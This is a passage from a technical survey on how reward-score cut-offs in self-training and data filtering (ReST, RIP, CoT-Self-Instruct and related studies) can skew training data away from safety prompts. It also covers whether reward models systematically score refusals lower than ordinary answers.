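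Studies of mathematical reasoning show a gap that seems to grow in this way. In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) ran five rounds of self-improvement with a model that answers questions about images. Each round used the same questions and restarted training from the same base model, so only the responses changed. The filter kept every correct response. The original questions were evenly balanced across five difficulty levels, but in the data the model generated, the easiest level made up 51.1% and the hardest was nearly absent.

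Over the rounds, questions that the model always answered correctly took up a growing share of the training data, while the share of those it answered correctly one time in four shrank. Guo and colleagues call this the Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer. Part of the shift may reflect learning, because a question moves from the second group to the first when the model learns to answer it reliably. But accuracy on test questions stopped improving after the early rounds, and with 16 responses per question it later declined. The remaining examples for a neglected category can also change. Responses to the hardest questions became 56.5% shorter, ending at an average of 136 tokens (words or pieces of words). They were the longest of any level in the first round and the shortest by the fifth.

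An earlier paper, *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (Ding, Xi and colleagues, 2024), tested whether the missing questions mattered. The researchers, too, fine-tuned the original pretrained model in each round. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three of the four models they tested got worse when they had only one or two attempts per question. Adding a reference solution for every question that the model had failed on all attempts improved results for every number of attempts they tried. These solutions restored the missing questions but also supplied correct reasoning that the model hadn't produced, so the gain can't be credited to the mix of questions alone.

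In both studies the categories are levels of difficulty, and a low pass rate means the model really does fail more often. The studies show that a loop can neglect a category even when it returns to the original prompts, but they don't test whether an offset on safety prompts would start the same process.

Liu and colleagues' guarantee for several rounds may not protect a small category that rarely passes. It assumes that all but a small fraction γ of questions have a pass rate above some fixed multiple of the average score, and the average score it guarantees cannot exceed 1 − γ. If a category that makes up 10% of the pool falls within the excluded fraction, the guarantee can hold even if the model learns nothing about that category.

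### Cut-offs that rise

Developers may also raise the cut-off during training. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, did this in a method that they tested on machine translation. ReST has two alternating steps:

1. In a Grow step, the current model translates each source sentence many times. The number of translations per sentence was 100 for the German-English dataset IWSLT 2014, 25 for the Chinese-English dataset WMT 2020, and 1,000 for an internal English-Chinese dataset called Web Domain. A reward model scores them all.
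2. In an Improve step, developers fine-tune the model on the translations that score above a cut-off. They repeat this step several times on the same scored translations, each time with a higher cut-off.

Gulcehre and colleagues scaled the scores from 0 to 1 and took their cut-offs from the sequence 0.0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. A cut-off of 0.0 kept the full dataset. They ran five Improve steps on IWSLT, four on WMT and two on Web Domain, and skipped the lower cut-offs in the shorter schedules. On WMT, for example, the first filtered step used 0.8.

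Within one Grow step, raising the cut-off doesn't compound the skew the way reusing survivors does. Any translation that passes 0.9 also passes 0.8, so the data kept at 0.9 is the same as if the 0.8 filter had never run. The mix still gets more skewed as the cut-off rises. In the two-category illustration with d = 1, the safety share is 2.4% when the cut-off keeps 30% of the pool, 1.3% when it keeps 10%, and 0.5% when it keeps 1%. The model also trains on the most skewed data last, although Gulcehre and colleagues lowered the learning rate at each step, which makes later updates smaller.

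The training data also included the original human translations, but these had to pass the same cut-off. Adding original examples therefore helps keep a low-scoring category in the data only if the reward model scores them higher than the model's own output.

A second Grow step partly reverses the skew if the model has improved, because it restarts from the original source sentences and higher scores make the same cut-offs easier to pass. If all scores in the illustration rose by 1 standard deviation, a fixed cut-off of 0.453 would raise the safety share of the kept data from 2.4% to 4.9%. A fractional cut would rise with the scores and keep the share at 2.4%. Gulcehre and colleagues describe RAFT as using a fractional cut, set at a fixed quantile of the current scores, which matches RAFT's global version. In ReST, a second Grow step with its own Improve steps raised the average score by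 5.3 points out of 100 on IWSLT and 0.8 on Web Domain.

Gulcehre and colleagues recognized that one cut-off for all source sentences could leave the harder ones with no training data. They also tried keeping the translations above a given percentile for each sentence, so that every sentence contributed. On IWSLT, this gave broadly similar results to a single cut-off, so the skew may have been mild or may have done little harm in that setting. But the comparison used the average reward score on held-out sentences, which would barely change if a small group did much worse.

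### Unequal spread and upward offsets

Two categories can have the same average score and still lose different fractions of their responses. If safety scores vary half as much as ordinary ones, fewer of them reach a high cut-off, but fewer also fall below a low one. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studied this effect in hiring and college admissions. In its model, two groups of candidates have the same distribution of true quality, but the estimates of quality are noisier for one group. Selecting the candidates with the highest estimates underrepresents the less noisy group when fewer than half of all candidates are selected, and the noisier group when more than half are.

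The table applies the same idea to the running example. In the two right-hand columns, safety and ordinary scores have the same average and differ only in spread. If the two categories' scores did not differ in average or spread, the safety share would be 10% throughout.

| Fraction of pool kept | Safety scores lower by 1 | Safety scores half as spread out | Safety scores twice as spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
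| 10% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 24.5% |
| 30% | 2.4% | 5.6% | 13.0% |
| 50% | 3.6% | 10% | 10% |
| 70% | 5.1% | 11.9% | 8.7% |

At 30% retention, halving the spread of the safety category's scores removes about as much of its data as a gap of half a standard deviation between average scores. At 10% retention, it removes more than a gap of a full standard deviation would. Comparing only the average scores would not reveal the problem in either case.

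Taking the best response to each prompt before filtering magnifies this effect too. The best of 16 responses scores on average 1.77 standard deviations above its category's mean, and the standard deviation for safety prompts is only half as large. The best safety responses therefore score 0.88 points lower on average, even though the category means are equal. If the filter kept the top 30% of these best responses, safety prompts would make up about 0.02% of the kept data.

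Scores could be less spread out because judges disagree or because a language model answers many safety prompts with nearly identical refusals. Neither cause makes the responses worse than others. Emelianov and colleagues prove that, in their model, selecting the same fraction of each group strictly increases the average true quality of those selected.

Suppose, for example, that true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both categories, that safety scores measure it exactly, and that noise raises the standard deviation of ordinary scores to 1. Noise then accounts for three quarters of the variance in ordinary scores, so an ordinary response that scores 0.48 has an expected quality of only 0.12, while a safety response with the same score has a quality of 0.48. A cut-off at 0.48 would keep an ordinary response just above it and discard a safety response just below it that is probably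 better. This argument holds only if the extra spread is noise. If ordinary responses really vary more in quality, the high-scoring ones should be kept.

The skew can also favor safety prompts. If their responses score 0.5, 1 or 2 standard deviations higher, a cut-off that keeps 30% of the pool raises their share from 10% to 15.6%, 21.4% or 29.9%. The share can't exceed a third, which it reaches when the filter keeps every safety response. A downward offset of 1 standard deviation changes the share by a larger factor than an upward one, dividing the original 10% by four. Whether real reward models score safety responses higher or lower has to be measured.

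### Variation between prompts

The illustration treats all prompts in a category as alike, so scores vary only between responses to the same prompt. Real scores also vary from one prompt to another within a category. The between-prompt share is the fraction of score variation that comes from differences between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated it for 18 publicly released reward models and AI judges on HelpSteer, a dataset of responses with human ratings of helpfulness. The estimates ranged from 0.45 to 0.65, compared with 0.26 for the human ratings.

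This changes the best-of-16 results because picking the best response reduces only the variation within prompts. The selected responses' scores therefore remain more spread out, and the gap has less effect. With a between-prompt share of 0.5 in each category and d = 1, the safety share after best-of-16 and a 30% cut is about 1.6%, twice the earlier figure. Extra samples also raise the safety share less under a fixed cut-off, because some prompts score low on every attempt. With 16 attempts and a cut-off of 0.453, the safety share reaches 5.0% instead of 7.3%.

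An absolute cut-off makes the retention rate hard to hold steady. For each of six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cut-off to keep 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. These cut-offs kept 26% to 35% of the other half. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset of the same kind, they kept 46% to 60% of the responses for five of the six models. In the illustration, increasing retention from 30% to 50% with the gap fixed at d = 1 would raise the safety share from 2.4% to 3.6%.

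Real scores also may not follow a normal distribution. This matters most for strict cut-offs, which depend on the few highest scores in each category.

An average gap can also hide differences within a category. If half of the safety prompts have no gap and the other half have a gap of 2, the average is still 1. A 30% cut then leaves a safety share of 5.4%, which looks better than the 2.4% for a uniform gap of 1. But 98% of the surviving safety responses come from the half with no gap, so the training data contains almost none from the other half.

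## Do reward models score safety prompts lower than other prompts?

The calculations above assumed that average scores differ between categories. At least one real reward model scores safety data almost 3 points lower on average than helpfulness data. But few researchers publish average scores by category, and reward models differ in how they score refusals, so it is unclear how common this gap is.

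### The gap on HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF is a dataset of human preferences that Anthropic released in 2022. For its "helpful" part, crowdworkers asked an AI assistant for help and chose the more helpful of two responses. For its "harmless" part, they tried to provoke harmful responses, and the less harmful response in each pair is labeled "chosen".

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, trained a reward model on both parts with the Bradley-Terry loss. Its average scores were:

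| Part of HH-RLHF | Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | −1.39 | −2.26 | 0.87 |
| Harmless | −4.15 | −5.23 | 1.08 |

In both parts, the chosen responses score higher on average than the rejected ones, as the model was trained to do. But the rejected helpful responses score 1.89 points above the chosen harmless ones. If the Bradley-Terry formula applied across prompts, that difference would mean an 87% chance that a judge prefers the rejected helpful response.

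Averaged over chosen and rejected responses, the gap between the two parts is about 2.9 points. Its effect on a filter depends on the spread of scores, which Ouyang and colleagues do not report. If the standard deviation within each category were 2 points, the gap would be 1.4 standard deviations, and a cut-off that keeps 30% of the running example's pool would reduce the safety share from 10% to about 1%. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the share would fall to about 4%.

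Ouyang and colleagues also found a disparity between chat and safety data on RewardBench, which the reward model hadn't seen in training. They call such disparities "reward unfairness" and state, without testing this, that rejection sampling with these scores makes a model more helpful but less harmless. They scored the responses that came with the datasets. A developer doing rejection-sampling fine-tuning would score new responses from a current model, and the gap on those could be larger or smaller.

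### Two losses meant to even out the scores

To reduce the disparity, Ouyang and colleagues borrowed a measure of fairness from research on sharing network resources. They treat the score as a resource and each preference pair as a recipient. Pair i receives its margin, the amount by which the chosen response outscores the rejected one:

aᵢ = r(xᵢ, y_chosen) − r(xᵢ, y_rejected).

The measure has an adjustable constant. At the setting they used when tuning the method, it becomes

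F(a) = (Σ aᵢ)² / Σ aᵢ².

F is largest when all the margins are equal. Two pairs with margins of 1 and 1 give F = 4/2 = 2, while margins of 0.5 and 1.5 give F = 4/2.5 = 1.6. Ouyang and colleagues added this measure to the Bradley-Terry loss in two ways:

- Fairness Regularization subtracts it: loss = average of −ln σ(aᵢ) − α F(a).
- Fairness Coefficient multiplies by it: loss = (average of −ln σ(aᵢ)) × F(a)^γ.

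The constants α and γ control how much the measure counts, and the usual settings were 0.1 and 0.5. With either loss, the score distributions for helpful and harmless data moved closer together. Accuracy on preference pairs, in percent, barely changed:

| Loss | HH-RLHF helpful | HH-RLHF harmless | HH-RLHF average | RewardBench safety | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 74.38 | 73.23 | 73.81 | 77.43 | 78.11 |
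| Fairness Regularization | 73.49 | 73.62 | 73.55 | 78.24 | 78.38 |
| Fairness Coefficient | 74.30 | 73.62 | 73.96 | 76.76 | 77.50 |

A reward model therefore doesn't need the large gap to rank responses to the same prompt. The overall level of the scores also moved. On HH-RLHF, the plotted scores run from roughly −12 to 2 for the Bradley-Terry model and from roughly −2 to 10 for the model trained with Fairness Regularization. A cut-off of 0 would fall near the top of the first range and near the bottom of the second.

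It is puzzling that the method worked, because F uses only differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores leaves both losses unchanged, so neither loss directly penalizes the gap. The two parts also started with fairly similar average margins, 0.87 and 1.08.

Another problem is that the Fairness Coefficient loss, as printed, would favor uneven margins, the opposite of what Ouyang and colleagues intended. It multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss, which is always positive, by F, which is larger when margins are more even. More even margins therefore increase the total that training minimizes. If their code matches the formula, the two losses rewarded opposite things and both still narrowed the gap, so the measure of fairness is unlikely to be the cause. The extra term may have changed the offsets as a side effect, because a reward model's weights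 affect both margins and offsets. Variation between training runs could also have contributed, and Ouyang and colleagues don't report repeated runs that would rule it out.

Ouyang and colleagues' test of data selection doesn't settle the question either. For each prompt in AlpacaEval 2, they sampled up to 64 responses from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model and used each reward model to select the best. With the same number of samples, the two fairness-trained models selected better responses than the Bradley-Terry model. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the fairer distribution of scores. But a gap between categories has no effect on best-of-n selection, so the improvement must come from better ranking within prompts. AlpacaEval 2 also measures general helpfulness, not safety.

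The same is true of their experiments with direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. Adding the fairness terms raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.71% to 20.48% and 21.10% for a Llama 3 model, and from 18.93% to 21.05% and 19.72% for a Qwen2.5 model. Ouyang and colleagues didn't measure whether any of these models became safer, or compare the reward models using a reward cut-off applied across prompts.

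### Low-scoring prompts and low-scoring refusals

A good refusal can score low because all responses to its prompt score low, or because the reward model penalizes refusing. Low scores across a whole prompt affect only selection that compares responses to different prompts, such as an absolute cut-off. A penalty on refusing can also make best-of-n choose a harmful answer over a refusal to the same prompt.

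Suppose a simplified reward model gives up to 2 points for useful detail and subtracts points for harmful content. Step-by-step instructions for removing a wine stain earn 2 points, advice to see a dry cleaner earns 1, and a bare refusal of a dangerous request earns 0. A detailed harmful answer to that request earns 2 points minus the penalty.

| Penalty for harmful content | Wine instructions | Dry-cleaner advice | Refusal | Harmful answer | Best-of-n on the dangerous request | Kept by a cut-off of 0.5 |
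|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | picks the refusal | both laundry answers |
| 0.5 points | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | picks the harmful answer | both laundry answers and the harmful answer |

With the larger penalty, the reward model ranks the responses to each prompt correctly, but the cut-off removes the dangerous request from the training data. With the smaller penalty, the request stays in the data with the wrong response, which trains the model to comply. A developer who only counted the surviving safety prompts would see no loss, so developers also need to check which responses survive.

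Some reward schemes give bare refusals low scores on purpose. In the safe-completions method that Yuan and colleagues describe, each response gets one score from 0 to 1 for safety and another for helpfulness. The combined reward is zero if the response is clearly unsafe and low if it is safe but unhelpful. Helpfulness includes offering safe alternatives, so a refusal that does this can still score highly. Best-of-n with such a reward would pick the most useful refusal, but an absolute cut-off could discard a safety prompt entirely if the current model answers it only with bare refusals.

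Refusals need not score lower than ordinary answers. *Pragma-VL* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, uses a harmlessness scale from −2 to 2. A refusal without an explanation gets 0, the same as a normal answer to a harmless question. A refusal that explains the risks and guides the user toward safe alternatives can get 2. On this scale alone, a high cut-off would favor well-handled safety prompts over harmless questions.

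Researchers can test whether the prompt itself lowers the score by pairing the same reply with many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this with a reply that thanked the user for the question and promised to help. They correlated its score on each prompt with the average score of the real responses to that prompt, and for five of their reward models the correlation ranged from −0.01 to 0.40. The prompt alone therefore seems to account for part of the score level in some reward models and almost none in others. They tested general prompts and didn't separate out safety prompts. In the running example, a developer could pair this reply with all 1,000 prompts and compare its average score on the 100 safety prompts with its average on the rest.

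### How other reward models score refusals

Most of the evidence is about how reward models rank responses to the same prompt. *RewardBench* (2024) tests whether a reward model prefers a refusal to a harmful answer, and an answer to a refusal when the prompt only sounds dangerous. One reward model, built on the open language model Mistral-7B, preferred the refusal in 82% of pairs with dangerous requests and 99% of pairs with offensive ones. It preferred the answer in 86% of pairs with prompts that only sounded dangerous. It evidently doesn't penalize refusing in general, but these comparisons don't measure whether it scores safety prompts lower overall.

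How well refusals score depends heavily on the reward model's training data. Tanwar and Atanasova (*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, 2026) trained 54 small reward models on the helpful part of HH-RLHF, the harmless part, or both. The harmless-only models preferred the refusal in 97% and 99% of cases on average on two sets of prompts that called for refusal, but preferred the answer in only 12% and 6% on two sets that called for an answer.

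For these models, refusing seems to raise the score on almost any prompt. A cut-off based on such a model could keep refusals to harmless questions and discard good answers. The models trained on both parts mostly kept the preference for refusing harmful requests. They correctly ranked 84% to 86% of the cases that at least one specialized model had ranked correctly. Their scores were also closer to zero, even when the ranking was right.

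*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes how OpenAI combined a reward model trained only for helpfulness with scores from explicit safety rules. On prompts that call for a firm refusal, the combined score ranked the ideal refusal first, slightly bad responses next and very bad ones last, which the helpfulness model hadn't done reliably by itself. Before plotting the scores, the researchers subtracted the ideal response's score from the other responses' scores for each prompt, because different prompts might have different base rewards. This makes the ranking easier to see but removes the score levels that would show a gap between prompt categories.

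Newer reward models give conflicting scores. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them, along with GPT-4o as a judge. Each scored five ways of handling a request: a direct refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, a vague partial answer and a full answer. Each request came in three versions, with no stated motive, a benign motive or a malicious motive.

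On 45 requests that sound harmless, most of the reward models favored full or partial answers when the motive was benign and direct or explained refusals when it was malicious. On 440 requests that sound harmful, QRM-Gemma-2-27B and a reward model from the Tulu series ranked the full answer first whatever the motive, while the others ranked it lower. With QRM-Gemma-2-27B or the Tulu model, even best-of-n would tend to select compliance with harmful requests, and removing prompt-level differences in reward wouldn't prevent this.

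There is less evidence about average scores. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025), a study of a small language model, used one reward model to score responses to both harmful and ordinary prompts. A response to a harmful prompt counted as harmless if it scored −3 or higher, while a response to an ordinary prompt had to score above −2 to count as helpful. The lower cut-off for harmful prompts is consistent with lower scores for safety responses, but the cut-offs could also differ because harmlessness and helpfulness are different standards.

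More encouragingly, Meta found in *Llama 2* that average reward scores rose with human ratings of response quality on both helpfulness and safety test prompts. Meta concluded that a single response's score could measure its quality, even though it had trained the reward models on pairs of responses. But it compared scores with ratings separately for each set of prompts, and it used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, so the same score could indicate a good response on one scale and a mediocre one on the other.

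Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used 17 released reward models and AI judges to look for score shifts between groups of prompts in HelpSteer2. When they split the prompts in two ways by topic, average scores differed by less than 0.15 standard deviations. Such a split could hide a low-scoring category if it were small. A topic that made up 5% of all prompts and scored a full standard deviation lower would reduce the average of its half by only 0.1 standard deviations.

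The difference was clearer when prompts were split by length. All 17 reward models gave lower average scores to responses to the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings of helpfulness hardly differed. Average scores can therefore vary between groups of prompts even when people rate the responses about equally. If safety prompts were longer than the rest, for example because users wrapped harmful requests in elaborate stories, a fixed cut-off could remove more of them for that reason alone.

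Some benchmarks leave out refusals, so they can't provide evidence on them. *RMGAP* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow different users' preferences, discards a safety prompt if any of the generated responses contains a standard refusal.

### What could explain the gap?

One possible cause is that refusals are short and contain little of the detail that raises scores on other prompts. Ouyang and colleagues found that their Bradley-Terry model's scores were distributed differently for responses under 50 tokens and responses of 300 or more. Length may matter less in HelpSteer2, where Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that adjusting the scores for human ratings of each response's complexity and verbosity changed the between-prompt share by at most 0.02. But HelpSteer2 consists of general requests, so this result may not apply to a category with many refusals.

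Training a reward model mostly on helpfulness data would strengthen this effect. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses a helpfulness reward model trained on general conversation, instruction following and reasoning, and a separate safety model trained on adversarial prompts. A helpfulness model trained on this kind of general data has many chances to learn that detail is good but few to learn what makes a good refusal.

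Human judges may also dislike refusals. Zheng and colleagues asked 480 people to rate responses while imagining a given motive. On a seven-point scale of helpfulness, direct refusals scored 3.68 points below full answers, and vague partial answers scored 1.42 points below. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to give direct refusals low scores. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on users' reactions in real conversations and uses an AI model to check whether each refusal was justified. Without such a check, complaints from users who wanted something harmful could count against a correct refusal.

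The low scores may also be partly correct. Crowdworkers wrote the prompts in the harmlessness portion of HH-RLHF to provoke bad behavior, so both responses in a pair can be harmful, and the chosen one may only be less so. A reward model can learn to penalize harmful content from pairs where one response is more harmful than the other. It will then give both responses low scores when both are harmful. Removing them with a cut-off would be right, but the category would still lose its training examples.

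These causes could produce the pattern in HH-RLHF without any arbitrary offset. In the simplified reward model with a 3-point penalty, the good laundry answer scores 2, the poor one 1, the refusal 0 and the harmful answer −1. Ouyang and colleagues report four averages in the same order: chosen helpful, rejected helpful, chosen harmless, rejected harmless. The reward model learned how much to reward detail and penalize harm from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, but those values also determine how its scores compare across prompts.

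The pattern also suggests that a penalty on refusing isn't the main cause. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmless-only models learned from this data to prefer refusals, so the chosen harmless responses are probably refusals more often than the rejected ones. If refusing lowered the score overall, the chosen responses should score lower, but they score 1.08 points higher on average. So best-of-n should usually work on these prompts, while a single cut-off for the whole dataset would remove most of them.

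The undetermined offset could still account for some of the gap. Ouyang and colleagues obtained a smaller gap from the same preference pairs at nearly the same accuracy, so the pairs don't determine its size. The random seed also affects how scores vary across prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained five small Bradley-Terry models that differed only in their random seed, the between-prompt share on HelpSteer ranged from 0.60 to 0.76, compared with 0.42 to 0.48 for five models trained on ratings, which do constrain the offset.

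Two experiments would help separate the explanations. Researchers could train the HH-RLHF reward model several times with different seeds. If the gap changed size or direction between runs, that would suggest arbitrary offsets, while a stable gap would suggest that the model learns it from the data. They could also replace the dataset's harmless responses with new ones that human judges had rated good. If those still scored about 3 points below good answers to ordinary requests, poor responses in the original data couldn't be the explanation.

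## Where are absolute cut-offs used, and has a shift in topics been observed?

Several published methods apply one cut-off to prompts on every subject, and in the best-documented case it removed nearly all the safety prompts. In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) filtered 20,000 prompts from real users' conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 refused 12.27% of the original prompts on safety grounds at least once in three attempts. After a cut-off on reward scores, such prompts made up 0.04% of those that remained. The researchers counted this as a benefit and didn't test how it affected the safety of the trained model.

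### How RIP chooses prompts

RIP (Rejecting Instruction Preferences) selects prompts for direct preference optimization. It aims to remove unclear prompts, such as a piece of film dialogue with no request attached. Yu and colleagues reasoned that a model has to guess what an unclear prompt means, so some of its responses will be poor and their quality will vary widely.

In the main experiment, RIP works as follows:

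1. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, the model being improved, writes 64 responses to each prompt.
2. ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, scores them.
3. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form the training pair.
4. The prompt stays only if the lowest-scoring response scores high enough and is long enough, and if the gap between the two scores is small enough.

Yu and colleagues tried cut-offs at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each measure and got the best results with all three at the 50th. At that setting, a prompt's lowest-scoring response had to score at least 0.126 and have a length of at least 1,878 (apparently in characters), and the gap could be at most 0.042. Only 4,538 of the 20,000 prompts met all three conditions.

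Per-prompt offsets affect only the condition on the lowest score. On the original pool, the cut-off is a percentile, so this condition in effect ranks all prompts against each other. Yu and colleagues reused the same number on other pools, which made it an absolute cut-off. The last two columns of the table give length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| Prompts and trained model | Source of scores | Lowest score | Length | Gap | Prompts kept | Unfiltered | Filtered |
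|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts, Llama 8B | ArmoRM | ≥ 0.126 | ≥ 1,878 | ≤ 0.042 | 4,538 of 20,000 | 48.4 | 57.8 |
| User prompts, Llama 70B | ArmoRM | ≥ 0.126 | ≥ 1,878 | ≤ 0.042 | 17,725 of 40,000 | 54.3 | 67.7 |
| Synthetic prompts, Llama 8B | ArmoRM | ≥ 0.126 | ≥ 1,878 | none | 16,261 of 20,000 | 49.1 | 58.3 |
| User prompts, Llama 8B | AI judge, 0 to 10 | ≥ 8 | ≥ 1,399 | ≤ 1 | 5,999 of 16,837 | 40.1 | 44.3 |
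| HelpSteer2, Llama 8B | human ratings | none | ≥ 1,303 | none | 5,081 of 10,161 | 25.2 | 34.6 |

With the 8B model and user prompts, scores also rose from 37.9 to 43.1 on Arena-Hard and from 41.5 to 45.6 on WildBench, two tests built from difficult user requests. RIP beat unfiltered training sets of the same size. A filter that used a much larger language model to judge only the prompts kept a similar number (4,299) but scored 45.5 on AlpacaEval 2, below the unfiltered result.

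All five of WildBench's task groups improved. Creative tasks, planning, mathematics and coding gained between 4.3 and 4.9 points, while information seeking gained 1.6. Any shift in topics caused by the filter therefore didn't prevent gains in these broad groups, though none of them tests safety.

It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from reward scores. On HelpSteer2, the best filter used only the length of the lower-rated response. Yu and colleagues also tested each condition separately on user prompts. The unfiltered model had an average ArmoRM score of 0.1831 on 470 validation prompts. Keeping the better half of the prompts by lowest score, by length or by gap raised this to between 0.1854 and 0.1857. Keeping the half whose best responses scored highest, as best-of-n followed by a cut-off does, raised it only to 0.1839. These tests used ArmoRM both to select the data and to evaluate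 the results, so they may overstate the value of its scores.

### Safety prompts before and after RIP

Yu and colleagues published the share of safety prompts before and after each filter. One refusal by GPT-4 was enough for them to label a prompt unsafe, so the label would include many borderline requests that deserve an answer. They also had language models rate the quality of the prompts themselves. The revised version of *R.I.P* gives these shares:

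| Filter | Low-quality prompts | Unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 12.27% |
| Lowest score | 10.4% | 0.04% |
| Length of the lowest-scoring response | 13.9% | 0.02% |
| Gap | 17.7% | 8.07% |
| All three | 8.9% | 0.00% |

The original pool contained about 2,450 unsafe prompts. If half of all prompts passed the condition on the lowest score, only about four of the prompts that passed were unsafe. RIP therefore removed a much larger share of the unsafe prompts than of the low-quality prompts it was designed to catch.

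The count doesn't prove that ArmoRM gives low scores to every response to a safety prompt. RIP filters on the lowest score among 64 responses, so a single low-scoring refusal is enough to remove a prompt. Suppose the model answers the question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge well 60 times and curtly refuses four times. If the good answers score 0.16 and the refusals 0.08, RIP removes the prompt because 0.08 is below the cut-off of 0.126. Best-of-n with the same cut-off on the highest score would keep it.

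The results for the gap, which offsets don't affect, support this explanation. Removing prompts with large gaps also lowered the unsafe share, from 12.27% to 8.07%. Scores must therefore have varied more on unsafe prompts than on others, as you would expect if the model answered some of them on one attempt and refused them on the next.

An offset alone would have to be very large to produce the same loss. In the two-category illustration, with a between-prompt share of 0.5 and a gap of 1 standard deviation, a filter that kept half the pool based on each prompt's lowest score out of 64 would retain roughly 12% of the safety prompts. RIP's score condition kept about 0.2%, which would require a gap of more than 2 standard deviations.

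Correcting the scores wouldn't bring these prompts back, because the length condition removed them just as completely. A good refusal rarely needs 1,878 characters, and Yu and colleagues note that the lowest-scoring responses to unsafe prompts are typically short.

The same conditions removed some clear and harmless requests. One group of 646 prompts asked for a very short reply to a chat message, and most failed because the responses were short. Another 466 prompts mostly asked for comic stories about fictional characters, such as one about Shrek bathing in a bog. Yu and colleagues attribute the short, low-scoring responses to the model's reluctance to write such stories in detail. They argue that these prompts teach the model little when it trains on its own responses. Even if that is true, the filter drops the requests the model is most likely to refuse unnecessarily.

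Yu and colleagues suggest that filtering out unsafe prompts might make a model safer. They acknowledge that their reward scores weren't designed to measure safety, and recommend safety evaluations as future work.

### The topic shift in CoT-Self-Instruct

*CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by a team that included six of RIP's seven authors, used RIP's global cut-off to filter training prompts generated by a language model. It reports that applying one threshold to all the prompts shifted the distribution of topics, because scores are distributed differently in each category. This directly confirms the mechanism, and it comes from people who had used the filter successfully, but the paper doesn't give the size of the shift or identify the categories that lost prompts.

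Their solution is to make prompts compete in small groups:

1. Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct sorts a set of existing prompts, the seeds, into eight categories.
2. The researchers build 5,000 few-shot prompts, each of which shows a language model two seeds from the same category as examples.
3. The language model writes 32 new prompts from each pair of examples.
4. A reward model scores several responses to each new prompt, and the lowest of those scores becomes the prompt's score.
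5. The new prompt with the highest score in each group of 32 goes into the training set.

This produces 160,000 candidates and keeps 5,000, one from each group. If 500 of the few-shot prompts use examples about business and marketing, 500 of the kept prompts will come from those examples, however low the category's scores are. If the researchers instead ranked all 160,000 together and kept the top 5,000, only about 40 business prompts would be kept, assuming they scored 1 standard deviation lower than the rest, with equal spread.

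The method works as a quota for each category, although the researchers introduced the categories to avoid unnatural combinations, such as a new prompt based on one storytelling example and one coding example.

Offsets still matter inside each group, because the 32 candidates are different prompts. If one candidate tends to draw refusals and the other 31 don't, it will probably lose. The method protects only the categories on its list, which are:

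- writing and storytelling
- technical and programming
- creative and design
- data and analysis
- education and research
- communication and support
- business and marketing
- miscellaneous

There is no safety category, and the seeds would have contained few prompts to put in one, because they were the roughly 4,000 user prompts that had passed the original RIP filter. According to the RIP paper, that filter left no unsafe prompts. Choosing one candidate per group can't restore a subject that an earlier cut-off removed from the seeds, even though it can preserve their mix of subjects.

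The researchers don't report a comparison between the modified filter and a global cut-off on the same 160,000 candidates, so the benchmark results don't show how much harm the shift did. Compared with no filtering, the modified RIP raised the average over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard from 53.9 to 54.7. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the AlpacaEval score rose from 58.5 to 63.2, while the Arena-Hard score fell from 62.0 to 60.2.

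### A measured loss of information-seeking prompts

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) report figures on a topic shift under a similar filter in *Fixing It in Post*. They took about 100,000 examples from each of two public supervised fine-tuning datasets, Tulu and SmolTalk. An AI model labeled each example's task and rated how clear the user's request was, and each response also received a reward score.

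The filter kept only examples whose request had the highest rating. Conversations with several turns also needed the maximum reward of 5, and single exchanges needed a reward above the median. About 80,000 examples passed. Information seeking made up 25% of the Tulu sample and 20% of the SmolTalk sample, but only 12% of the kept data. The filter therefore retained about 21% of the information-seeking examples and 45% of the others.

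In the two-category illustration, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations between average scores would produce the same difference. The real gap in reward could be smaller, because some examples failed on the clarity of the request.

Djuhera and colleagues suspected that the filter had removed examples that teach a model to follow instructions and write code. They added about 3,000 examples from the underrepresented categories, with slightly lower quality requirements, and trained two models on each version.

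| Training data | Llama 8B, instruction following | Llama 8B, school mathematics | Llama 8B, coding | SmolLM2, instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu sample (100,000) | 66.0 | 65.9 | 50.6 | 49.1 |
| SmolTalk sample (100,000) | 65.7 | 67.7 | 52.4 | 47.9 |
| Filtered (80,000) | 64.4 | 66.6 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Filtered, with 3,000 added | 63.9 | 69.5 | 51.2 | 52.5 |

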